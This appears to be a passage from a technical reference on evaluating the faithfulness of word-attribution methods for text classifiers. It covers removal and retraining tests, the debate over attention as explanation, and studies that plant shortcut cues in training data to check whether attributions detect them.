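What these numbers mean depends on the classifier's output for an empty text. If the classifier in the table gives an empty text a probability of 0.50, removing every word lowers the output by 0.42, and the person's words account for a sixth of that. If it gives an empty text 0.85, removing every word lowers the output by only 0.07, and the person's words account for all of it. Carton and colleagues therefore rescale both measures by the difference between the outputs for the full text and the empty one. One model they examined, which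 detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, classed even an empty comment as harmless. Without rescaling, a rationale with no words had a sufficiency of 0.971 for the comment "makes sense . have a good one .".

On long reviews, the gap between tokens selected by attribution and tokens selected at random can be very small. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, tested a range of methods on Llama-3.1-8B by replacing the selected tokens with vectors of zeros. Their removal measure is lower when the probability of the correct answer falls further.

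| Tokens removed | IMDb reviews | Questions about a passage |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.4 | 50.6 |
| Plain gradient | 84.5 | 50.0 |
| Gradient times input | 82.7 | 34.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 81.3 | 17.9 |
| Last-layer attention | 79.7 | 22.0 |
| The paper's new method | 69.3 | 17.7 |

The answer to a factual question is usually in a few words of the passage, whereas a long review repeats its verdict in many places. This probably explains why integrated gradients do well on the questions and poorly on the reviews. A weak removal score on a review can therefore reflect repetition in the text as well as a bad attribution. However, the new method's score of 69.3 shows that the other methods missed tokens that mattered.

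### Text unlike anything in training

The main objection to all these tests is that they run the classifier on kinds of text it never saw in training. People don't write reviews with the adjectives cut out, and three words surrounded by mask symbols are even less like a real review. BERT learned to handle masks, but only when they covered 15% of the tokens, and its later training on sentiment used whole reviews.

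Suppose that removing any three words from the example above lowers the probability from 0.92 to 0.75 because the classifier handles broken text badly. Then 0.17 of the comprehensiveness of 0.52 does not depend on which words the attribution selected. Careful studies estimate this effect by removing the same number of random words and report the result as a random baseline. The estimate is rough because random choices often fall on words like "the", and removing a few of those distorts a review less than removing its opinions.

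A more thorough approach is to train a new model on masked data, so that a loss of accuracy can't come from unfamiliarity with masking. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this procedure as RemOve And Retrain, or ROAR. The researcher scores the inputs of every training and test example, masks the highest-scoring share in each example, trains a new model on the masked data and measures its accuracy. The paper repeats the training five times for each method and each share.

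Because ROAR retrains the classifier, it tests a different model from the one the attribution explains. For the "but" classifier from the start of this reference, a perfectly faithful attribution gives all the credit to "but". If a researcher masks "but" in every review and retrains, the new classifier will learn from words like "wonderful" instead, and its accuracy may even rise. Under ROAR, the attribution would then count as worthless. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that ROAR mostly indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset, whereas removal without retraining measures the particular model.

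The paper that introduced ROAR notes that when several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained model can use the positions of the gaps as a cue. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in the scores. Retraining is a good way to find out whether the masked words carried information about the label, but finding out whether an existing classifier used them requires testing that classifier.

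### Soft masking and the number of words kept

Zhao and Shan proposed another reply, soft masking, in 2024. It treats each attribution score as the probability that the word stays in the text, instead of choosing a fixed set of words. A word with a score of 0.9, for example, stays 90% of the time. The program masks a word by replacing its embedding with zeros, then averages over many random versions of the text.

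The change in the output is the Hellinger distance between the model's next-token probabilities before and after masking, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Let d₀ be this distance when the program masks everything. The two measures are:

soft sufficiency = (d₀ − d when words stay according to their scores) / d₀

soft comprehensiveness = (d when words go according to their scores) / d₀

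Soft sufficiency cannot go below zero.

Huang and Chan found a serious flaw in soft sufficiency. The expected number of words kept is the sum of the scores, so a method that assigns high scores keeps more of the text and looks more faithful. On IMDb reviews with Llama, last-layer attention kept 17 words on average and had a soft sufficiency of 0.052, while integrated gradients kept 18 and reached 0.089. Random scores kept 80 words and reached 0.132, higher than every established method in the comparison.

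Huang and Chan's correction makes every method keep the same share of words, π, on average. It raises each score to a power α, chosen so that the new scores average π. Suppose one method gives three words scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. The methods rank the words identically, but the first keeps 1.5 words on average and the second only 1.07. Squaring the first method's scores gives the second's, so the two get the same result after the correction. They repeat the test with π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

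These are the paper's corrected results for 2,000 sentences from SST. The same paper proposes Grad-ELLM, a method that combines gradients with attention.

| Scores | Llama, sufficiency | Llama, comprehensiveness | Mistral, sufficiency | Mistral, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.592 | 0.296 | 0.453 | 0.336 |
| Gradient times input | 0.588 | 0.303 | 0.439 | 0.384 |
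| Integrated gradients | 0.577 | 0.304 | 0.451 | 0.435 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.586 | 0.315 | 0.414 | 0.431 |
| Random | 0.549 | 0.312 | 0.317 | 0.466 |

All the methods beat random scores on sufficiency. On comprehensiveness, random scores beat every method with Mistral and every method except Grad-ELLM with Llama. The methods did better on the longer IMDb reviews, where six of the eight tested beat random scores with Mistral, though only three did with Llama.

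Huang and Chan emphasise that Grad-ELLM has the best average comprehensiveness for both models across five datasets. For Llama, that lead depends on one set of yes-or-no questions, where the measure goes far above 1 and Grad-ELLM scores 2.398. On the other four datasets, last-layer attention averages slightly higher, 0.57 against 0.55. They also report that methods beat random scores only when more than about half of the words remain. They can't tell whether this is because the model needs context to do the task or because the methods put their top words in the wrong order.

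Soft masking probably does not answer the original objection at all. In Huang and Chan's formula, each word in any one version of the text is either intact or entirely zeroed, so each version has missing words, just as in ordinary masking. The method is soft only in that it averages over these versions. Huang and Chan acknowledge that the masked inputs may still differ from natural text.

### Human words in the same tests

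These tests need only a set of words, so they work equally well on words that people marked. In two language-model results described in earlier sections, masking the human words changed the output about as much as masking the attribution's words, or more. Carton and colleagues ran the broadest such study on trained classifiers. They tested human rationales from six datasets, two of them film reviews, on logistic regression, random forests, a recurrent network and RoBERTa.

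The human rationales often scored poorly. In five of the six datasets, they were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests, although RoBERTa was the most accurate model. Their comprehensiveness, however, was higher for RoBERTa, at between 0.3 and 0.5, than for the two simple models, where it was very low.

The simple models show high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness, but every rationale will score this way if a model's output hardly changes whatever words are deleted. The scores therefore don't show that the simple models rely more on the words people mark. Carton and colleagues warn against comparing these measures across models without care. Even for a single model, the values kept changing during training after accuracy had levelled off. Most of the changes were small, but they could determine which of two attribution methods scores higher when the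 scores are close.

High sufficiency doesn't guarantee correct labels either. Human rationales had a sufficiency of about 0.85 for RoBERTa on both SST and a set of reading-comprehension questions. When RoBERTa saw only the rationales, its accuracy fell on SST but rose on the questions. Sufficiency measures how far the probability moves from its original value, and some of those changes correct mistakes.

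Carton and colleagues also found that when they dropped random words from the rationales, sufficiency fell slowly and comprehensiveness fell quickly for both sets of film reviews. This suggests that the marked words are redundant. A few of them are enough to support the label, so the model still predicts it when some are missing from the rationale, and predicts it again once some are returned to the rest of the text.

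### Marked expressions and LIME's words, with retraining

Wagner and Foster (2023), in *Investigating the Saliency of Sentiment Expressions in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, applied the same retraining test to words marked by people and to attributions. The task is to judge the sentiment towards one aspect of a restaurant or laptop. For example, "I love where it is located but the service leaves much to be desired" is positive about the location and negative about the service. Expert annotators had marked the words expressing sentiment towards each aspect for an earlier project.

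Wagner and Foster fine-tuned BERT on full sentences and scored the words with LIME and with gradient times input. They then trained new classifiers for each kind of mask, with twelve random seeds, and tested them on sentences masked the same way. The table gives average accuracy.

| Words | Only these visible | Only these masked |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 84.6% | 69.3% |
| Marked expression for the aspect | 90.1% | 78.1% |
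| All marked expressions in the sentence | 87.5% | 72.8% |
| LIME's top quarter | 82.6% | 69.3% |
| Gradient's top quarter | 79.3% | 75.1% |
| Random quarter | 72.2% | 80.8% |

A classifier given none of the sentence's words still scores 69.3%, because its input includes the aspect, the type of product and the number of words. Answering "positive" every time would score 65.8%.

A classifier retrained on only the quarter of the words that LIME chooses is nearly as accurate as with the full sentence. One retrained on the other three quarters gets 69.3%, the same as with no words at all. It seems likely that the original classifier relied on LIME's words too, but the experiment doesn't test this directly, because every masked result comes from a newly trained classifier.

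Accuracy on the marked expressions, at 90.1%, is higher than on full sentences, and Wagner and Foster conclude that the full-text classifier doesn't make full use of these expressions. That conclusion is fair, but the annotators had also done part of the classifier's task. To mark the expression about the service, they had to work out that "love" refers to the location, and masking "love" then removed a misleading word. When the classifier received all the marked expressions in a sentence, its accuracy fell to 87.5%.

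The masking could also reveal a sentence's label. Annotators had marked nothing in neutral sentences that expressed no opinion, so the classifiers may have learned that a sentence without masks was probably neutral. With all marked expressions masked, accuracy was still a few points above the no-words level, and neutral sentences accounted for most of that difference.

The words LIME selected overlapped only moderately with the expressions people marked. Wagner and Foster ignored function words and measured overlap with F1. Selecting every word in the sentence gives an F1 of 60.6 (out of 100), and LIME and the gradient beat that only slightly, and not in every run. When Wagner and Foster chose the best number of words for each sentence, LIME's F1 rose to 84.2, but using the human marks to choose that number would help even a random ranking. LIME and the gradient also selected words such as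 "food" and "service", which name the aspect without expressing sentiment. A classifier needs those words to find the right opinion, so a faithful attribution should include them.

So the marked expressions and LIME's top quarter both carry most of the information needed for the label, but they share only some of their words. Judging LIME by its overlap with the annotators' markings would have underrated it.

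### The dispute over attention weights

Researchers often presented the attention weights in recurrent networks as explanations. The best-known argument about faithfulness began when several groups asked whether these weights have much to do with the output.

Jain and Wallace used Kendall's τ to compare attention weights with two other measures of importance, the gradient and the leave-one-out score. The table shows the average τ for negative and positive predictions.

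| Comparison | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and gradient, recurrent network | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.37, 0.37 |
| Attention and leave-one-out, recurrent network | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.30, 0.31 |
| Attention and gradient, network without context | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.65, 0.66 |

Attention agrees with the gradient much better in the last row, where the vector at each position depends only on the word there. Jain and Wallace concede that τ gives too much weight to the order of irrelevant words. But this should also have lowered τ in the last row and between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which generally agreed with each other more than either did with attention.

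Jain and Wallace then changed only the attention weights, leaving the rest of the network as it was. For the review with "what a waste of time", the network had put a high weight on "waste" and given a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed this output by 0.006. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the original and found a set that emphasized "was" and still gave 0.01. They argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction. In most of their datasets, they found very different weights that gave almost the same output for a large share of the texts.

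For example, suppose a review has three words, and the vectors at their positions would give log-odds of −4.5, −4.6 and −4.7 on their own. Attention takes a weighted average of the vectors, so any set of weights gives log-odds between −4.7 and −4.5, and a probability between 0.009 and 0.011. A recurrent network can produce vectors this similar because it carries information from word to word, so every position may already contain information about the sentiment of the whole review before attention is applied.

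In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test of attention. They asked only whether the weights identify the vectors that matter to the layers after attention, whatever those vectors contain. They trained networks to predict ratings for IMDb, Yelp and Amazon reviews and topics for Yahoo questions. Then they set chosen weights to zero and scaled up the others to keep the total at one, which kept the averaged vector from shrinking to a size that did not occur in training.

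In one design, attention weighs whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per text. Removing the sentence with the highest weight nearly always had more effect than removing a random one, which counts in favour of attention. But in 84% to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the predicted class.

Serrano and Smith then removed items from the top of the ranking down until the predicted class changed. They compared the attention ranking with one based on the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight. In every network that mixed context into the vectors, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. The comparison somewhat favours the gradient, which estimates the effect of changing an attention weight, because the test itself changes attention weights. Even so, smaller decisive sets existed than those the attention ranking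 identified.

The amount of context also mattered here. When each vector drew on only a few neighbouring words, the class changed after far fewer removals than in the recurrent networks. With no context, attention did at least as well as the gradient. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy guide to importance and should not count as a justification for a decision.

### The reply, and what remains

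Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the altered weights. A network learns its attention weights together with its other parts, so weights inserted afterwards do not come from any model. Such weights are also too easy to find, because an average IMDb review has 179 of them and they only have to produce one number. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that attention can be an explanation without being the only one.

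Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the networks needed attention. With every attention weight fixed at the same value, F1 on the positive class fell only from 0.831 to 0.822 on SST and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDb. The difference was also small on two news datasets, which they dropped because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They kept SST as a borderline case. This result should worry anyone who draws bars from such a network, because the bars would look just as convincing on a dataset where the weights contribute almost nothing.

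To make a fairer adversary, they trained a complete second network to give the same predictions as the original with different attention. For each text, training minimised

difference in predictions − λ · difference in attention

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on changing the attention. They measured the distance between two sets of weights by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69 for weights with no overlap. Networks trained only to match the predictions ended up at 0.08 on SST and 0.04 on IMDb. With λ at 0.001, the distance rose to 0.62 on both, while F1 was 0.815 on SST and 0.905 on IMDb, close to the original networks.

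Jain and Wallace's central finding held up under the stricter test. A network can learn to classify reviews about as well as before while attending to mostly different words. Wiegreffe and Pinter say this should make people hesitate to look to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation". They also found that changing the weights one review at a time, as Jain and Wallace did, makes alternative weights that work as well look considerably easier to find than they are.

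Their evidence in favour of attention comes from another test. They took a simple network that processes each word without context and made it combine the words using weights from outside the network. The table gives its F1.

| Source of the weights | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.824 | 0.905 |
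| Trained adversary | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original network's attention weights were the most useful, and the adversary's were much less useful than equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter infer that ordinary training makes attention pick out words that are meaningful for the task, and that an adversary can't easily imitate this.

This is good evidence that the weights are not arbitrary, but not that they are faithful, because the test measures how much the highlighted words help a different network. The adversary classified reviews well while giving its weight to words that were nearly useless on their own, so it must have been getting its information from the context stored in the vectors. If one recurrent network can do this, a high weight on "waste" in another doesn't establish that the network relied on that word.

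The two sides disagree more about the standard for a faithful explanation than about the experiments. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the dispute to the assumptions described above. Jain and Wallace expect similar decisions to have similar explanations, while Wiegreffe and Pinter ask whether a whole alternative model with the same predictions exists. Both papers allow that attention can be useful in some settings. Reading attention weights as word attributions is best supported in networks where each vector depends only on its own word, and least supported in recurrent networks. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both positions rest mainly on experiments, and cites later work arguing that whether attention counts as an explanation depends heavily on the task.

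Tests on current language models have not settled whether attention is faithful. Huang and Chan deleted tokens from Mistral's input in order of their scores, 5% at a time. On both SST and IMDb, deleting by last-layer attention changed the label more than deleting by any other method's scores. But in their soft test of comprehensiveness on SST, last-layer attention did worse than random scores for Mistral. Both tests remove the words that the method ranks as important, so a claim that attention is or isn't faithful to Mistral has to specify how the words were removed.

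## Whether a match with human words is evidence of faithfulness

A match between attribution bars and the words people mark is weak evidence that the bars are faithful. When a classifier relies on a shortcut, a match is evidence against faithfulness, because faithful bars would highlight the shortcut. Much of what researchers know about this comes from classifiers they trained on texts with a planted cue, because they know what these classifiers depend on and can check the bars against it.

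### The argument in three steps

People who find a good match reassuring rarely explain why, but their reasoning probably goes like this:

1. People mark the words that carry a review's sentiment.
2. A classifier that labels reviews accurately must use those words.
3. So bars that highlight those words report what the classifier used.

Step 1 is roughly true, which is enough for the argument. Annotators skip some evidence and disagree about which phrases to mark, but the phrases they mark carry enough sentiment to help a classifier learn.

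Step 2 fails if a classifier can be accurate without relying on the words people mark. Step 3 does not follow even when the classifier does use those words. A method might highlight "enchanting" because the classifier relied on it, or because the method tends to give emotive words high scores regardless of what the classifier does. A match is evidence of faithfulness only if unfaithful attributions would match human words less often than faithful ones.

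Suppose a developer gives a method a 50% chance of being faithful. If faithful bars match people's marks on 60% of reviews and unfaithful bars on 50%, a match raises that chance only to 55%. But if an unfaithful method would most likely pick out emotive words, its bars might match on 80% of reviews, and a match would then lower the chance to 43%. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) similarly argues that evidence that a language model explains people's choices has to rule out a system that merely supplies plausible reasons.

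### Accurate classifiers that use something else

Film reviewers often include a rating such as "7/10". Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) point out in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* that BERT classifiers trained on IMDb reviews learn to largely ignore the rest of a review that contains a rating. A person might mark the rating too, so this shortcut need not cause a mismatch with human choices. Researchers who want a cue that nobody would mark usually have to insert one into the data.

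In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) took 500 of the film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues had marked and changed the punctuation in a quarter, half or three quarters of them. They changed every full stop and question mark to an exclamation mark in positive reviews, and every full stop and exclamation mark to a question mark in negative ones. The words stayed the same, so the human rationales still applied.

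They then fine-tuned BERT and DeBERTa, a later model of the same kind, and tested them on reviews that followed the punctuation rule, reviews that reversed it and reviews with their original punctuation. The table gives F1 averaged over the two labels and three training runs.

| Model | Training reviews altered | Rule holds | Rule reversed | Original punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 25% | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.89 |
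| BERT | 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| BERT | 75% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| DeBERTa | 25% | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| DeBERTa | 50% | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| DeBERTa | 75% | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.88 |

With half the training reviews altered, BERT got practically every label right when the rule held and every label wrong when the researchers reversed it. A review full of praise was labeled negative if its sentences ended in question marks. But the same BERT scored 0.83 on reviews with their original punctuation, so it had also learned something from the words, even though it didn't use them when the planted cue was present. A classifier that can use sentiment words therefore may not have used them for a particular review.

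An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem, because developers usually test on texts from the same source as the training data. If half of the test reviews had also followed the rule, BERT would have scored about 0.9 overall.

A rule that covers half the training data is an extreme case. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a much rarer and more natural cue in short excerpts from IMDb reviews. One actor's name appeared only in positive training reviews and another's only in negative ones. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to choose the label. With the names in just 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews, its accuracy on the test reviews was:

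| Test reviews | "Positive" actor | Original actor | "Negative" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Negative | 33% | 70% | 87% |

When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, GPT-2 misclassified every test review that contained the actor associated with the opposite label. In a test with even fewer planted names, a name that appeared with its usual label only 80% of the time still lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points when it appeared in reviews with the opposite label.

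Step 2 is therefore false as a general rule, but a developer can test whether it holds for a particular classifier. Kaushik and colleagues' BERT classifier gave most reviews the correct new label after people rewrote them to reverse their sentiment. It must have been responding to many of the words that people changed, and those words are much closer to what people consider decisive than punctuation is.

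### Whether the methods find a planted cue

If a classifier depends on a planted cue, faithful bars should put the cue first. Bastings and colleagues used this to compare attribution methods on BERT and a recurrent network. Their texts were SST sentences, IMDb reviews and Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic or harmless. They invented special tokens that did not occur in the original texts and used them in three kinds of cue:

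- **Single token:** one special token means "positive" and another means "negative".
- **Token in context:** the same two tokens determine the label, but only if a third special token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are in the text, and the one that comes first determines the label.

To plant a cue, they copied a real example, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the label according to the rule, regardless of what the text expressed. The copies made each dataset 20% larger. For cues with more than one token, they also inserted single special tokens into some ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that a model had to learn the combination.

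Before testing any attribution method, the researchers checked that the models really used the cues. On test texts where the cue determined every label, models trained with the cue were at least 99.7% accurate. Models trained without it were 50% accurate, so the rest of the text didn't help predict the labels. Planting the cues lowered average accuracy on the original test texts by at most 0.6 percentage points.

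The score for each attribution method is its precision, the share of its top-ranked tokens that belong to the cue. For the single-token cue, only the top token counts, and for the other two, the top two count. A random ranking of a 20-token sentence would have a precision of 0.05 for the single token. These are the results on SST:

| Method | Recurrent: single | Recurrent: context | Recurrent: ordered | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: ordered |
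|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of vector | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean of entries | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
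| LIME, 3,000 copies | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The best method for one model can be among the worst for the other. The length of the gradient vector identified nearly every cue for BERT, but only about half of the tokens in two-token cues for the recurrent network. Gradient times input always identified single-token cues for the recurrent network but missed them in 71% of sentences for BERT. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because it has direct connections that bypass its layers. LIME did reasonably well on both models.

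A good result on a simple cue doesn't guarantee a good result on a harder one. On the longer IMDb reviews, gradient times input still found the single token every time in the recurrent network, but its precision for the token in context was only 0.35. Precision also doesn't measure how far down the ranking the second token is. For the ordered pair in toxic comments, two versions of the gradient had similar precision on the recurrent network, 0.56 and 0.60, but to find both tokens a reader would have to go 13 places down the first ranking on average and 21 down the second.

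The choice of baseline also affects the precision of integrated gradients. With BERT, the zero baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues recommended gave the same precision as gradient times input, which takes far less computation. Using the mask symbol as the baseline raised precision on the single token from 0.29 to 0.71. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

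These results are a problem for step 3. When gradient times input misses the planted token in BERT, some other token has the longest bar. If that token is "wonderful", the bar will look right even though the label came from the planted token. Bastings and colleagues didn't count how often this happened, but nobody looking at the bar would have reason to suspect the error.

They also give an example without a planted cue. In one SST sentence, the length of BERT's gradient ranked the token "eastwood" highest, gradient times input and LIME ranked it lowest, and integrated gradients ranked it near the middle. A developer who suspected the classifier of reacting to famous names could find evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

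Planted-cue tests have limits too. Bastings and colleagues used one training run per model, and a method that finds an invented token with a perfectly consistent meaning may miss a weaker cue. The tests also measure only whether a method ranks the cue first, not whether its scores for the other words are accurate.

The actor names that Eshuijs and colleagues planted in reviews are closer to a natural shortcut. The researchers compared the scores of a planted name with those of a random name in the same reviews. LIME and the researchers' new method both separated the two better than integrated gradients did. The new method traces how much information about the label GPT-2's attention heads take from each token. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between positions in the text. When the researchers switched off the heads the new method singled out, the average loss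 of accuracy from the wrong actor fell from 30 percentage points to 6. This is good evidence that the heads carried the shortcut, and it doesn't depend on how sensible the scores looked. But the researchers designed the method after studying how GPT-2 processes these same names, and they say it needs testing on other shortcuts.

### Training an attribution to look human

Another way to test step 3 is to improve the match on purpose and see whether the classifier changes. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, studied a kind of training that minimises

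classification loss + λ · explanation loss

The explanation loss measures how far one chosen attribution is from the human rationale, and λ sets the weight of this loss. Researchers who use this training hope that the classifier will learn to rely on the words people mark, and so perform better on unfamiliar texts.

Ferreira and colleagues trained a model related to RoBERTa on SST, using rationales that Carton and colleagues derived from phrase ratings. They measured how well the attribution used in training matched the rationales, and did the same for several attributions not used in training. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers, and DecompX tracks each token's contribution through the whole network. The table gives the AUC for the match, where 0.5 is chance, and the F1 for classification, both averaged over 15 training runs.

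| Training | Last-layer attention | Attention rollout | Gradient times input | DecompX | F1, SST | F1, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.944 | 0.944 |
| Last-layer attention guided | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.943 | 0.951 |
| Attention rollout guided, strict limit | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.911 | 0.924 |

Guiding the last layer's attention raised its AUC from 0.36 (worse than chance) to 0.79, but the scores for the other attributions in the table stayed the same. The researchers checked the attention in each layer and found that only the last layer's had changed. Training had apparently reduced the explanation loss by changing that layer, while the earlier layers went on using the same words as before. Someone who saw only the attention bars would think the classifier now used words much more as people do.

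In the last row, Ferreira and colleagues guided a method that covers all the layers and pushed the explanation loss close to the lowest value they could reach. This time every attribution moved towards the human rationales, so the classifier probably came to rely more on those words. But F1 fell by about 3 points on SST and 2 on Yelp. When they did the same with gradient times input, F1 on Zaidan and colleagues' film reviews fell from 0.91 to 0.76, though results varied widely between runs.

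That loss of accuracy is another difficulty for step 2. If accurate classifiers already depended mainly on the words people mark, making them do so should barely reduce their accuracy. The evidence is suggestive at best, since a strict limit on one part of the loss function could make training harder whichever words it favoured.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude from the unchanged attributions that guiding the last layer barely changed what the classifier relied on. This assumes that those attributions would have changed if the classifier had relied on something else. An experiment by Herrewijnen and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that. They guided BERT's last-layer attention towards the human rationales while training it on the reviews with planted punctuation. As a control, they guided it towards the same number of random words. The table shows the results for one version of the explanation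 loss, with three quarters of the training reviews altered.

| Attention guided towards | F1, original punctuation | F1, rule reversed | AUC of SHAP scores with human rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Random words | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Human rationales | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.55 |

On reviews with their original punctuation, BERT improved greatly when the researchers guided it towards the rationales, so it must have learned to use the words better. Yet the SHAP scores hardly changed, so stable scores are poor evidence that a classifier still relies on words in the same way.

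The guidance did not remove the shortcut, and BERT still misclassified almost all the reviews that had the rule reversed. Guidance helped more in some other settings. With a quarter of the training reviews altered, it raised BERT's F1 on reversed reviews from 0.07 to 0.27. With three quarters altered and a different explanation loss, it raised DeBERTa's F1 from 0.05 to 0.37, while guidance with random words gave 0.20. With another loss, random words did about as well as the rationales.

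The match with human rationales may be too insensitive a measure here. The average review in this experiment had 489 tokens, 33 of them marked. Suppose that 25 planted punctuation marks have the highest scores, as they should if they decided the label. If nobody marked any of them and the other tokens are in random order, the AUC is 0.47. A perfectly faithful account of the shortcut would therefore score only 0.03 below random bars, a difference that few people would notice.

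The actual scores show no sign of the shortcut. With half the training reviews altered, BERT's SHAP scores had an AUC of 0.55, against 0.53 for a BERT trained on 500 unaltered reviews. The comparison is fair only for reviews that contain the planted punctuation, because BERT used words to some extent in the others. Even so, a developer who relied on the match with human words to find problems would have had no reason to prefer the classifier trained on unaltered reviews.

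### Agreement between methods, and measured effects

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, found that agreement between attribution methods can be misleading too. This matters to developers who distrust human rationales and might look for such agreement instead, although the study scored features inside a model, not words.

They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many distinct features, on one layer of GPT-2 Small. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict the sentiment of SST sentences from these features, and applied SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input to the probe. Then they changed the features one at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how much each change shifted the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

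For a non-linear probe, the three methods' rankings of 116 features correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. Their correlations with the direction of the effects were slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

A second experiment used 100 pairs of sentences that differed by a known edit. The researchers either added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. They then checked how well SHAP scores picked out the features whose activity had changed. The AUC was 0.792 for inserted sentiment but 0.520, close to chance, for deleted sentiment. GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions, so the model did respond to them. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes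 too little to detect.

A weakness of the design is that the methods explained the probe, while the researchers measured effects on GPT-2. A faithful account of the probe could disagree with those effects because GPT-2 uses the features differently. So the results don't prove that SHAP misdescribed the probe, but they show that methods can agree with one another fairly well and still poorly predict what happens when someone changes the model's features.

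Few studies have directly correlated the match with human words and faithfulness, text by text. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, did so for GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral models on about 400 texts each. For each text, they measured how much the highest-scoring fifth of the tokens overlapped with the human rationale, and how often those tokens preserved the prediction better than random ones did. The correlation was between -0.04 and 0.04 for every model. With this many texts, they could reliably detect only correlations of 0.14 or more in either direction, so a small relationship may exist. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the result might be different for sentiment.

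*A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) compares whole models on another task. Its RoBERTa models had some of the best matches with human rationales, but researchers often found it harder to isolate the internal circuits behind those models' predictions. Several BERT models showed the opposite pattern. These results are less directly relevant to attribution bars, because how easily researchers can isolate a circuit depends on the network, not on the word scores.

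### The case for the inference

A match does carry some information, and the best evidence for this also comes from Herrewijnen and colleagues. Without planted cues or guided attention, their more accurate models tended to have SHAP scores that were closer to the human rationales. These are the results for the film reviews:

| Training reviews | BERT, F1 | BERT, AUC of SHAP scores | DeBERTa, F1 | DeBERTa, AUC of SHAP scores |
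|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| 200 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| 500 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 1,472 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.61 |

SHAP's match with human words improved as BERT learned the task, so its scores must reflect something about the model. A method that highlighted emotive words regardless of the classifier would match equally well in every row. The most natural explanation is that BERT came to rely more on words that express sentiment and SHAP partly captured this. Atanasova and colleagues' untrained control networks support the same conclusion, since the match disappeared when BERT was untrained.

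However, the evidence here is how the match changes with training. A single AUC of 0.61 could come from a partly faithful method or from one with a mild preference for emotive words, and only comparison with less trained models helps to tell which. The match is also only loosely related to accuracy. DeBERTa's match rose from 0.54 to 0.61 while its F1 barely changed, and Wang and colleagues found almost the same match for two networks with very different accuracies.

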